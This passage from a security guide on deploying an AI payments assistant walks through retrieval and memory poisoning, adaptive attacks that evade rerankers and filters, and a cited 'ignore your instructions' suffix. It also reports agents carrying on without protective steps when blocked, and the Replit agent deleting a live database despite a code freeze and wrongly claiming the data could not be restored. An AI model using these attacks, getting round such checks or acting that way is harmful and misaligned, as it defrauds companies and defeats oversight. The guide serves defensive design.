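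The attacker does have to guess the question and the embedding model. A string tuned on a small Qwen model got the text retrieved only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's embeddings, although strings tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across targets. The question is easier to guess, since the payments assistant asks much the same thing about every invoice. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and tuning against several wordings at once reversed that drop.

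Chang and colleagues also ran the whole attack on the Enron email archive, planting one email for each of ten common questions. In a system of several cooperating GPT-4o agents, the email led to the theft of SSH keys, a kind of login credential, in about 80% of runs. A single GPT-4o agent ran the malicious code in only 2% to 4% of runs. The researchers suggest that in the multi-agent system, the agent that ran the code received the request from another agent it trusted and never saw the email behind it. Models newer than GPT-4o may refuse more often, but the retrieval half of the attack doesn't depend on which model writes the answer.

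These were adaptive tests of vector search alone. Many pipelines add a reranker, a second model that rescores perhaps a hundred candidates and passes on the best few. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained a small reranker on genuine questions and documents only. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%, and of a plain injected instruction from 67.2% to 2.4%. They appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, so that a planted passage gained nothing from containing it. Pipelines that skip this step may not get the same benefit.

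They then adapted the attack by having a language model write the false passage like an encyclopaedia entry that opens with the false answer, which brought success back to 63.0%. With access to the reranker, they changed about five characters per passage and reached 72.2%. A single planted passage still succeeded 58.6% of the time. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) similarly reports that splitting documents into chunks and reranking them greatly weakens existing attacks, but that a redesigned attack does substantially better.

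A reranker can also help the attacker. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered Amazon product descriptions so that a shopping assistant would recommend those products. With the candidates held fixed, adding a reranker raised the average success rate of seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points. Their reranker was a general language model that read ten descriptions and wrote out a new order, whereas Yang and colleagues used a small model that only produces scores. A plausible explanation is that a reranker able to follow instructions can also follow planted ones. If so, the small scoring model is the safer choice, but this compares two fixed tests on different tasks.

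Yin and colleagues also measured the two probabilities separately. Under keyword search, descriptions with a standard "ignore your instructions" suffix reached the answering model 15.5% of the time and won a recommendation 12.0% of the time. One set of persuasive descriptions written by a language model reached it 61.0% of the time and won a recommendation 46.5% of the time. Once in the context, the two kinds worked about equally well (77% and 76%), so nearly all the difference in their overall success came from how often they reached the model.

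Keyword search does not solve this problem. In the shopping tests, about 90% of the texts that language models wrote survived keyword retrieval. *RAGuard* (2026) reports that its poisoned documents had almost no effect on BM25, a standard keyword method, even when they made up 30% of the store, but those documents specifically exploited vector similarity.

### Filters that inspect retrieved passages

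Researchers have proposed many filters that run between the search and the answer. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which limits the influence of any one bad passage. TrustRAG groups similar passages, removes suspicious groups and tries to resolve conflicts among the rest. *TRIS* (2026) checks passages in three layers, the last of which tests for consistency. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions from two sources, which used different set-ups, so their rows aren't directly comparable.

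| Defence | Attack | Before | After | Tested by | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker trained on genuine documents | PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | Yang and colleagues | Fixed test |
| The same reranker | Tuned against the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% | Yang and colleagues | Adaptive test |
| RobustRAG added to the reranker | Tuned against the reranker only | 72.2% | 69.2% | Yang and colleagues | Fixed test |
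| TrustRAG added to the reranker | Tuned against the reranker only | 72.2% | 48.0% | Yang and colleagues | Fixed test |
| TRIS | PoisonedRAG | 67.0% | 3.0% | *TRIS* | Fixed test |
| Consistency layer added to the rest of TRIS | Reworded to evade TRIS | 32.0% | 15.0% | *TRIS* | Adaptive test |

Yang and colleagues' retrieval scores imply that about four of the five passages reaching the model were planted. This helps explain RobustRAG's poor result, because combining answers from different passages can't help much when the attacker supplied most of the passages. The filters are also slow. RobustRAG added about 13 seconds per question, TrustRAG about 8, and the consistency layer of TRIS 16 to 19. If an assistant handled 400 documents a day and searched once for each, that layer would add about two hours a day.

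The defences' good results may also be partly due to how researchers built the attacks. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that at least eight used poisoned passages containing the target question word for word. A filter can learn to spot the repeated question without recognising false content. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, the search still returned 93% of them, and the share that one published filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

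Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-positive rate, the share of genuine passages rejected, for the filter as deployed. Kumar and Sahaym measured rates of about 24% for the grouping stage of TrustRAG and 42% for another filter. In a contract store, a filter that rejects a quarter of the genuine clauses will cause wrong answers even without an attacker. Kumar and Sahaym also found that an attacker who knew the design of their own filter got 97.7% of planted documents past it.

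Attack success rate can also mislead when it is measured by matching words, because a response that mentions the false answer in order to reject it counts as a successful attack. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares answers to the same questions with and without a defence. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, an adapted version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so word matching showed no net improvement. But many of the new responses rejected the false answer, and when a language model judged which responses endorsed it, the count fell from 35 to 11. The paper also tests a detector based on search scores, which caught 59 of 60 affected answers with one planted passage and none with five.

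This evidence, mostly from fixed tests, suggests that a filter is worth running to generate alerts, but that having one doesn't justify indexing documents nobody has checked.

### Before a document enters the index

The more dependable way to prevent the forged passage from being retrieved is to keep it out of the index. In the example, only a few named staff may approve contracts, nobody may approve a document they submitted, and the assistant does not have permission to add anything. Email attachments go to a holding area that is excluded from all searches. The company also has to check for other routes into the index, such as a shared folder or wiki that the indexing software copies every night.

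A short proof, under stated assumptions, supports this control. A search can't return a passage that isn't in the index, whichever embedding model is used and however the attack is worded. The weak assumption is that the approvers will recognise a forgery.

The software that receives each document should also write a provenance record for it. The record should hold the submitting account, the channel, the time, the approver, any document it replaces, and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). It should exclude anything the document states about itself. Kumar and Sahaym assume that an attacker controls all the text and every self-declared field, and they exclude such fields from their scoring. Amendment 3 can carry any date and signature, but the record will still show that it came from a junior account last Tuesday. Every passage and vector derived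 from the file should carry the record's number so that staff can later trace answers and delete copies. This is expert judgement.

Screening should start by looking for differences between what a person sees and what the software extracts. Software can turn each page into an image, read the visible words and compare them with the extracted text. A white-on-white line would appear only in the extracted text. The hidden text in about 1% of the hireEZ résumés shows that people do submit such files. Classifiers that scan for instructions can also run at this point. But Amendment 3 contains no hidden text or instructions. No scan of its wording can establish whether Northgate agreed to it, so an employee has to call Northgate on a phone number already on file. That is feasible for a handful of new contracts a week, but not for 400 emails a day.

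Unapproved material, such as last month's correspondence, may still be useful, but it should go in a separate index. When the assistant checks a fee, the harness searches only the approved contracts. When the assistant drafts a reply, the harness may also search the correspondence. Ordinary software chooses the indexes based on the type of task, so a hostile email can't widen the search.

A simpler design keeps everything in one index, labels each passage with a trust level and relies on the model to weigh the labels. ASD's ACSC and its partners come close to this when they write that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources". Labels may help a little, but some evidence weighs against relying on them. When Dahal and Xiong used a prompt that told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsement of the attacker's answer with one planted passage rose from 35% to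 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. This was a fixed test of one prompt on one family of models, and it didn't use trust labels. Still, separate indexes remove the need to rely on the model to weigh labels.

### Permission checks when the agent searches

A contract store usually holds documents that only some staff may read. If the agent searches with its own broad access, anyone who can ask it a question can indirectly read the whole store. The search must therefore return only documents that the person the agent is working for may read. When no clerk is involved, the agent may search only the documents of the supplier whose invoice is open.

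Software can apply the restriction before or after the search. Filtering afterwards is easy to add to an existing system: fetch the ten best passages, then drop those the user may not read. Suppose the user may read 10% of the store, and permission has nothing to do with subject. On average one passage survives, and the chance that none does is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So the assistant would have no text to answer from about a third of the time, even if the store held a good passage that the user could read. Fetching 50 passages cuts that chance to about 0.5% but pulls still more forbidden text into the application, where a log or a programming error could expose it. In practice, permissions follow subject. A facilities clerk can probably read most cleaning contracts and no salary records, so real failure rates will vary widely between questions.

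Filtering after retrieval also lets an attacker block answers. Someone who can add documents to a restricted area could write ten passages that closely match a common question. These would fill all ten retrieval slots, and the filter would then remove them, leaving users without access to that area with no results.

Filtering first avoids both problems because the search ranks only permitted passages. But large vector databases usually search approximately, moving from one vector to its neighbours instead of checking them all. A strict filter can break those paths, so the search slows down or misses good matches. With only a few thousand contracts, the software can avoid this by comparing the question with every permitted vector. Filtering first is the better default for most deployments, based on expert judgement supported by the arithmetic above.

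Either method can fail if the index holds its own copy of the permissions. If the copy refreshes every night and a clerk leaves the legal team at ten in the morning, the assistant will keep finding legal documents for that clerk until the refresh. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn of the same fault in tool permissions. The remedy is to filter with the copy, then check the user's access to the remaining passages in the original document system and drop any that fail. Checking ten passages this way adds little overhead.

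Leakage between tenants, the separate customers of one hosted service, is a larger version of the same problem. A provider might keep 200 companies' contracts in one index and tag each passage with its owner. A query that omits the tag then searches all 200 companies' contracts. If each company has its own index and credential, the same mistake produces an error or returns only that company's data. Caches need the same separation, because a service that reuses saved answers for similar questions could answer one customer's question about Northgate's fee with the price another customer negotiated.

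The vectors are sensitive as well. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs the original data from its vectors. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists extracting sensitive information from embeddings and vector indices among the risks of RAG.

A simple version of the attack needs no special model. Suppose a thief has the vectors, can use the same embedding model, and knows the standard wording of a fee clause. If fees range from £1,000 to £10,000 in steps of £50, there are 181 possible clauses. The thief embeds each one and compares it with the stolen vector, and an exact match scores 1, apart from rounding error. Unfamiliar text would be harder to recover. On expert judgement, a company should still give vectors the same encryption, access rules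 and retention period as the contracts, and shouldn't treat a vector database as anonymised.

### Source references and deletion

ASD's ACSC and its partners ask that agents show where the key parts of a response came from. They warn that an agent supplied with documents may still answer from what the model learned in training, often without indicating it. References help with this if software checks them. The model gives the number of a passage and quotes the words it relies on. The harness then confirms that the search returned that passage and that the quoted words appear in it. If either check fails, the harness sends the answer back to the model or passes it to the clerk with a warning.

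A reference to Amendment 3 would pass this check, since the passage exists and does give the fee as £7,800. The provenance record might alert the clerk, because it shows a recent upload from a junior account with no approver, so the interface should display it beside the reference. For critical facts, the agencies also recommend confirmation from several sources. These have to be independent, so an email from the forger that mentions Amendment 3 would not count. Both recommendations are expert judgement.

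Deleting the forged file from the contract folder may leave its passages and vectors in the index, and copies of its content in cached answers, summaries, backups and the agent's own notes. Some databases mark a vector as deleted but remove it only later. The record number lets software find everything derived from the file. Once that material is removed, someone should rerun the original query to confirm that the passage no longer appears.

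Staff then have to find the decisions that Amendment 3 influenced. The agencies recommend logging what information the agent retrieved. Staff could use such a log to see that the amendment was in the context for, say, six answers over three weeks. Without the log, the company would have to recheck every answer about Northgate since the upload. This recommendation also rests on expert judgement, but the amount of rechecking it could save is enough to justify it.

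### Retrieval as a remedy and a risk

The six-agency guidance recommends retrieval to reduce hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that models produce when they lack information. The same part warns that inserting data from tools and memory into the context greatly expands the attack surface, and elsewhere the guidance cites web search as an example of a route for indirect injection. The agencies don't explain how to balance the reduction in hallucinations against the added security risk.

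In Yang and colleagues' tests, a system with a clean store and no reranker answered 33.4% of questions correctly. After the PoisonedRAG attack, it answered 8.8% correctly. Retrieval passes on whatever is in the store, so it reduces errors only to the extent that the store is more reliable than the model's own recall.

A deployer can therefore follow the recommendation for approved contracts and be much more reluctant to retrieve from the open web. The company doesn't control who edits a public page, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The payments assistant has no obvious need for web search. An agent that needs it can use one context for reading web pages and another for acting on company systems, so that a hostile page is never in the same context as the payment tool.

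### Memory as a store the agent writes to

An agent's long-term memory, the notes it saves for later tasks, is a retrieval store that the agent itself writes to. An attacker without upload rights can still send an email that the agent may save as a note.

Suppose an email from Northgate's hijacked mailbox says that its invoices no longer need an order number. In the email, this is plainly an outsider's claim. The assistant saves it as "Northgate invoices do not need an order number", which removes the only clue to its origin. When the note appears in the context three weeks later, it looks like company policy. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists memory among the places where poison can persist across queries or sessions.

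Researchers have demonstrated attacks on agent memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes memory-injection work in which a user's influence outlasts the original conversation, and an attack called Trojan Hippo, which poisons memory so that the attack can leak data or take control later. According to the paper, the damage is much harder to undo when several agents share a memory.

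Chang and colleagues measured how often an agent copies planted text into its own messages, although they used a mailbox instead of a memory. They planted an email with a phishing link and an instruction to copy both into any message the agent sent. In the strongest version, a GPT-4o agent passed on the link in 84% of runs and the self-copying instruction in 18%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in 74% and 64%. The agent's own output becomes the next poisoned document, because each copy lands in another mailbox that another agent may search.

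Chang and colleagues also cite EchoLeak, a catalogued vulnerability from 2025 in which a poisoned email could extract sensitive data without any action by the user. This field data concerns retrieved email rather than long-term memory, and the catalogue entry shows that the weakness existed but not how often criminals used it.

The controls resemble those for documents, and the case for them is expert judgement:

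- **Isolation.** Notes from one user's tasks should not appear in another's. For the payments assistant, the supplier matters more than the user, so a note made while reading Northgate's email should be searchable only when the assistant is handling Northgate. Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioning memory may prove more durable than filtering prompts.
- **Write provenance.** The harness, not the model, should attach to each note the record numbers of everything in the context at the time. The note then gets the trust level of the least trusted item among them.
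- **Expiry.** Northgate sends one invoice a month. A false note that lasts 30 days can affect one or two of them, while a permanent note can affect twelve in a year. Rereading a note shouldn't extend its life, or the agent could keep a poisoned one alive indefinitely.
- **Review.** Staff should be able to read, correct and delete notes, and to restore the memory to an earlier date. Reviewing every note would soon become a formality, so it makes more sense to require approval only for those that would apply to more than one supplier.

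Restricting what a note can contain is a stronger protection than any of these. If memory consists of a few fixed fields, such as a supplier's preferred language and usual invoice date, there is nowhere to store a false rule about order numbers. The payments assistant may not need even these fields, because the supplier records, purchase orders and approved contracts already hold what it needs to know about Northgate. In that case, the company can switch off long-term memory.

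## Limiting the agent's identity, permissions and tools

Keeping forged documents out of the index makes a wrong output less likely, while the assistant's permissions determine how much damage a wrong output can do. So far the assistant has used one company-issued credential for everything, which doesn't show who asked for a payment or which invoice it was for.

### An identity of the agent's own

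The quickest way to connect an agent to a business system is to give it an employee's login. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, describes this as a common pattern that destroys accountability. Suppose the payments assistant used the login of Priya, an accounts clerk. The log would show that Priya queued every payment, even those she never saw. The assistant would also have all her permissions, including permission to change a supplier's bank account. The company removed the assistant's tool for making that change, but any other tool that used her login might reach the same record.

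Sharing a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, can give programs permissions they don't need. If the assistant, a reporting program and a supplier-onboarding program all run as "finance-bot", the account needs the permissions of all three. The assistant can then enter new bank accounts, because onboarding requires that permission. When a payment goes wrong, the log shows only finance-bot, and disabling the account stops all three programs.

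ASD's ACSC and its partners ask developers to give each agent its own keys or certificates and make it a distinct principal, meaning an entity that access systems recognise separately. They also recommend keeping a registry of agents, comparing it periodically with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is missing from it. Besides the credential, OpenAI would record the software the agent consists of, the running copy, the task and often the session. If version 12 of a company's assistant turned out to misread credit notes, the company could use these records to find every payment that version had prepared.

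Existing identity systems don't fit agents well. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, points out that these systems are designed for long-lived human accounts, whereas agents may exist briefly, update themselves and act for many users at once. The group proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity.

### Delegation from sign-in to expiry

Delegation lets an agent use part of a person's authority without having that person's login. Following OpenAI's outline, Northgate's October invoice would go through these steps:

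1. Priya signs in through the company's single sign-on, which establishes who she is.
2. She opens the invoice and asks the assistant to process it. Ordinary software issues a task token, a signed piece of data that names Priya, the running copy of the assistant, the invoice and the permitted actions. These are to read Northgate's contract and purchase order, save a draft email and queue one payment of up to £4,800. The token lasts 15 minutes.
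3. When the model outputs a payment call, the harness presents the task token to a token service, along with proof of the assistant's own identity. The service returns a credential that works only at the payments system, only for that payment and only for two minutes. Searching the contract store takes a separate exchange.
4. The payments system checks the credential's signature, expiry time and intended recipient. It then checks the supplier, the amount and the order, and whether Priya and the assistant still hold the necessary rights.
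5. The task ends or the 15 minutes run out, and the token service issues nothing more for it. Staff can also revoke access early in an incident.

The harness keeps credentials out of the model's context, so a hidden instruction to print its passwords would not expose them. A thief might still find a credential in a log or configuration file. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which a system accepts from anyone who presents them. If a credential is stolen at a random moment, the thief can use it for an average of six months if it lasts a year, but only one minute if it lasts two minutes.

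NIST also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties a token to a cryptographic key. The harness signs each request with the private key, and the payments system rejects a token that arrives without a valid signature. A thief would then need both the token and the key. In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

Checking permissions only once, when the task starts, skips most of step 4 and can let an attacker misuse earlier approvals. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that relies on saved permission decisions. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent and reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

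Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested this difference on files, uploads, databases and payments. They approved an operation, changed the authority behind it (for example by revoking it or letting it expire) and then ran the operation. Software that relied on the original approval rejected none of the 112 outdated operations, while software that checked the current authority just before acting rejected them all. The test followed a fixed script, so it doesn't show how a model would behave, but the check doesn't depend on the model.

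Many invoices arrive when no clerk is signed in, so the mailbox software starts the task. OpenAI's outline allows for a token that names a system instead of a person. The company must decide what that system may request, because Priya's own permissions no longer limit the task. One reasonable policy lets unattended tasks read documents and save drafts, but holds payments until a clerk opens the invoice.

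### The overlap of three sets of permissions

An action should go ahead only if the user may do it, the agent may do it and the task needs it. If *U*, *A* and *T* are those three sets of actions, then

allowed = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

where ∩ means the actions that the sets have in common. OpenAI would have each access request establish who is acting, on whose behalf and within what bounds, which comes to much the same thing.

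Suppose Priya manages building-services suppliers. She may read their contracts, queue their payments and, after a phone call, change their bank details, but she may not read the company's contracts with its lawyers. The assistant may read any supplier contract and queue a payment against any open order, but it may not change bank details.

| Requested action | May Priya do it? | May the assistant do it? | Does the task need it? | Outcome |
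|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue £4,800 for Northgate's October invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Goes ahead |
| Read the law firm's contract, after Priya asks for help with its invoice | No | Yes | Yes | Only the user check blocks it |
| Change Northgate's bank account, after Priya believes a forged email and asks for the change | Yes | No | Yes | Only the agent check blocks it |
| Pay the lift-maintenance firm while processing Northgate's invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Only the task check blocks it |

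Without the user check, Priya could read legal contracts by asking the assistant about them. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's. Without the agent check, the assistant would change the bank account as soon as Priya asked, without anyone phoning Northgate. Without the task check, a hidden line in Northgate's invoice could trigger payments to other suppliers. The unauthorised subscription renewal in OpenAI's example also fails only the task check, since the vendor and amount were acceptable.

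The task usually narrows access the most. Suppose the assistant is allowed to read all 2,000 of the company's contracts, Priya is allowed to read 300, and the task requires only one. The task check reduces the number of contracts a hijacked run could expose from 300 to one.

This only helps if the attacker can't influence how the task is defined. If the model wrote the list of permitted actions after reading Northgate's email, a hidden line in the email could add actions to the list. Ordinary software should instead fill in a fixed template from the purchase order. A company can also lower the agent's privileges once the agent has read untrusted text.

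Fixed templates suit invoices, which are alike, much better than open-ended work such as finding out why cleaning costs have risen. In a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. For such tasks, OpenAI would pause the agent and require a new grant whenever it needs to go beyond its original scope. This is safer than giving it broad access from the start, but if requests are frequent, people may approve them without reading them.

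The overlap rule also can't catch a mistake that lies inside all three sets, such as paying Northgate £4,800 for cleaning that never took place.

### Approving tools and connectors

Many agents access their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and use outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that connects agents to a system such as the contract store. It sends the harness a list of its tools, with a description and an input format for each. The harness puts the descriptions in the model's context and passes the model's calls to the server. For authorisation, MCP relies mainly on OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. MCP defines how an agent and a tool exchange messages, but the company has to decide which tools the agent should have.

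Tool descriptions are part of the model's context, so they can influence it like any other text. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers publish malicious tools with names similar to legitimate ones. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with descriptions in a standard format. OpenAI suggests adding a gateway, software that checks every tool call and rejects any tool not on the list.

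An entry on the list might describe version 3.2 of a contract search tool, owned by the head of procurement. Only the payments assistant may use the tool, which reads one supplier's contracts and sends nothing outside the company. The owner reviews changes and can have the tool switched off. The version is pinned, so the company keeps running 3.2 until the owner approves 3.3.

Tools can also change after approval. A connector that could only read supplier records when it was approved may later gain an "update record" action. If the company approved the connector as a whole, the assistant can now change suppliers' bank details, although nobody decided that it should. The gateway should compare the connector's current actions, descriptions and input formats with the approved copy, and withhold anything new until the owner has reviewed it. This check gives less protection when the vendor runs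 the connector on its own servers, because the vendor can change what "search" does without changing its description. The company then has to rely on a credential with narrow permissions. This advice is based on expert judgement.

Some tools are dangerous only in combination. An agent with twelve actions has 66 possible pairs, and some attacks need three actions, so discussing every combination would take too long. A quicker method is to label each action by whether it reads sensitive data, takes in untrusted text, sends anything outside or runs code, then look for risky combinations of labels. Reading sensitive data and sending data outside is one such combination. OpenAI also singles out a command shell with unrestricted network access.

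The labels have to reflect what a tool can do, whatever its name suggests. The payments assistant reads confidential contracts and can't send email, but it could still leak them if someone added an exchange-rate tool that fetches any web address. The model could request an address on an attacker's server with Northgate's fee written into it, and the server would record the fee when it received the request. A version of the tool that accepts only a three-letter currency code would remove nearly all of this risk.

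Companies sometimes give an agent both a narrow tool and a powerful one, and expect it to use the narrow one where possible. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), using 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. The low-privilege tools sometimes failed temporarily, for example with a connection error. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks, while three stayed below 10%. Failures made unnecessary use more common even in GPT-5.2, one of the better models. It chose a high-privilege tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

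Labelling each tool with its privilege level helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models. The labels reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1% of tasks without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. These are fixed tests, and newer models may do better, but it is still easier to remove an unnecessary powerful tool than to get a model to avoid it.

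### Sandboxes and limits on outbound traffic

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. This isolation has to come from the operating system, the container or the network around the harness. OpenAI warns that a harness doesn't provide it by itself.

The assistant needs a sandbox even though it never writes or runs code. The software that extracts text from invoices opens files from strangers, and a flaw in it could let a malicious file run a program. The company can run that software in a new container for each file, with no credentials or network connection, so that a malicious invoice could corrupt little beyond its own extracted text.

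Outbound traffic is safest when the network blocks all but a short list of destinations. The assistant needs to reach the model provider, the contract store, the payments system and the service that saves email drafts. This list would have stopped the exchange-rate tool from contacting the attacker's server. But an attacker with an account at an allowed destination, such as a public file-sharing service, can still receive stolen data there.

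Agents on employees' own computers are harder to contain. NIST notes that people often run them under their own accounts, which gives the agents broad access and makes their actions look like the user's. It suggests using a hardened harness or a tightly controlled container. It also warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, so a sandbox should not contain any. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs, which would have prevented the log deletion in their software-update agent scenario.

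### The deletion of a live database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The agent's output also stated that he could not restore the data, but he later did.

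Nobody had attacked the system. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the agent's context, but the agent's database access still allowed deletion. Under the overlap rule, he had removed all changes from the task, but no software outside the model enforced that limit.

A separate credential for the development database would have limited the damage. The agent could still have deleted test data, but the live database would have rejected the same command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. These field data come from the customer's account and the company's acknowledgement.

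### When a control blocks a step

An agent keeps running after a call is blocked, and the model may then generate a different call that serves the same goal. Ma and colleagues studied what agents do when a protective step fails, such as a scan before an upload or a backup before an edit. They ran seven models on twelve tasks. When failures were aimed at the protective step, the agent carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. When failures were random, it did so in 9 of 247. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 cases, so a company that checked only the finished work would have missed the problem.

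Telling the model about the failure didn't reliably help. In another experiment, agents went ahead in 68 runs after a verification tool returned a genuine negative result. Even without an injected failure, about a third of runs lacked the required protection at some point.

Ma and colleagues then enforced the requirements outside the model. They recorded 97 losses of protection in 864 runs, all in runs without enforcement. They acknowledge that a correctly placed control should produce exactly this result. Their more useful finding is that some agents completed more runs when a refusal also pointed to a permitted alternative. In runs with failures, agents using GPT-4o mini, an older model, completed 9 of 35 when unsafe steps were only blocked and 21 of 33 when the refusal included an alternative. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while other models gained little.

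For the payments assistant, a refusal should therefore include the reason and a permitted next step. If nobody has verified Northgate's account, the payments system could return a message that the account is unverified and that the assistant may place the invoice in the verification queue. A bare error might lead the model to draft an email asking a clerk to pay by hand. The harness should also end the task after a small number of refusals, such as two, and should never grant wider access in response. OpenAI adds that staff need to know which control stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

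### Established practice and tests on agents

NIST regards agents' identity problems as largely the same ones that identity systems have had for decades. Separate accounts, least privilege, short-lived credentials and network restrictions were in use long before language models, and much of the experience with them carries over to agents. For example, a payments system that rejects expired credentials will reject them from a clerk, a script or an agent, provided that every payment goes through that check.

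Experience is a less reliable guide to safe levels of access for agents than for employees. Most employees given an unnecessary permission never use it, whereas an agent may try several ways to complete a task within seconds. Yang, Parkinson, Ma and their colleagues studied this behaviour using fixed tests in simulated or local environments. Their experiments don't measure how much a separate identity or a credential that expires after two minutes reduces losses in a working company. To estimate that, deployers have to rely on expert judgement and on how these controls have performed in other systems.

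### NIST's work and delegation through several agents

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper is mostly a list of questions, including how to handle "on behalf of" delegation and how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses. *Back to the Future* draws on those comments, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST plans to end the project with a practice guide based on working examples. The concept paper leaves out retrieval-augmented generation and, at first, outside agents from untrusted sources, so the guide may cover the assistant's payment tool better than its contract search.

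The least settled problem is delegation through several agents. Suppose the assistant asks a contract-checking agent to confirm Northgate's fee, and that agent asks a search agent to find the clause. If each agent passes on the token it received, the search agent ends up with authority to queue a payment. Each agent should pass on only part of its authority:

*T*₀ ⊇ *T*₁ ⊇ *T*₂

Here *T*₀ is the assistant's authority to read documents and queue a payment, *T*₁ is permission to read Northgate's contract and order, and *T*₂ is permission to read the contract alone. The symbol ⊇ means that each set contains the next. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification for carrying this information along a chain of calls and narrowing authority at each step. ASD's ACSC and its partners would require an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

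A company that runs all three agents and one token service can build this now. This is harder if a supplier's agent joins the chain, because the payments system must then rely on another organisation's record of who started the task and what they permitted.

Narrower authority also doesn't show where a request originated. An agent may act on a trusted agent's request without seeing the email that prompted it, as probably happened in Chang and colleagues' multi-agent test. Every token in the chain could still be valid. Tracking the origin of prompts and data, which Booth and colleagues list as an area to explore, might eventually help.

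Standards work on agent identity is still at an early stage. South (2025), lead editor of a white paper on agent identity, lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Two working groups discussed it, as did an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents.

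The payments company can avoid most of this difficulty by letting the assistant call tools but not other agents. If the company needs a second agent, it can give that agent read-only access, a credential that expires no later than the assistant's, and no right to delegate further.

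## Designing the workflow so that untrusted text cannot trigger actions

Permissions limit what the assistant can do with Northgate's invoice, but a hidden line in that invoice might still change which permitted action the model outputs or the values used in that action. A company can reduce this risk by designing the workflow so that outsiders' text never reaches the model that chooses the actions.

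This follows David C's advice to put deterministic controls ahead of filtering. The assistant has only a few tools, and an attack can move money only by making the assistant call one of them.

### Two rules for combining text and privileges

The Willison and Bista rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, is a simple place to start. To apply it, the harness can keep a list of everyone whose text is in the context. If *P*(*a*) is the set of actions that author *a* may request, then

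allowed = *P*(*a*₁) ∩ *P*(*a*₂) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*a*ₙ)

If the context holds both Priya's request and Northgate's email, the assistant can't queue a payment, because Northgate isn't allowed to queue one, even though Priya is. The assistant can do so only in a new context that excludes Northgate's text and any model-written summary of it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. Meta advises giving an agent no more than two of three capabilities within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

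The payments assistant has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' emails, searches confidential contracts and queues payments. Without A it could not read invoices, and without B it could not reach the contracts or the payments system. The most practical choice is to remove C by having the assistant prepare each payment and a clerk release it. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

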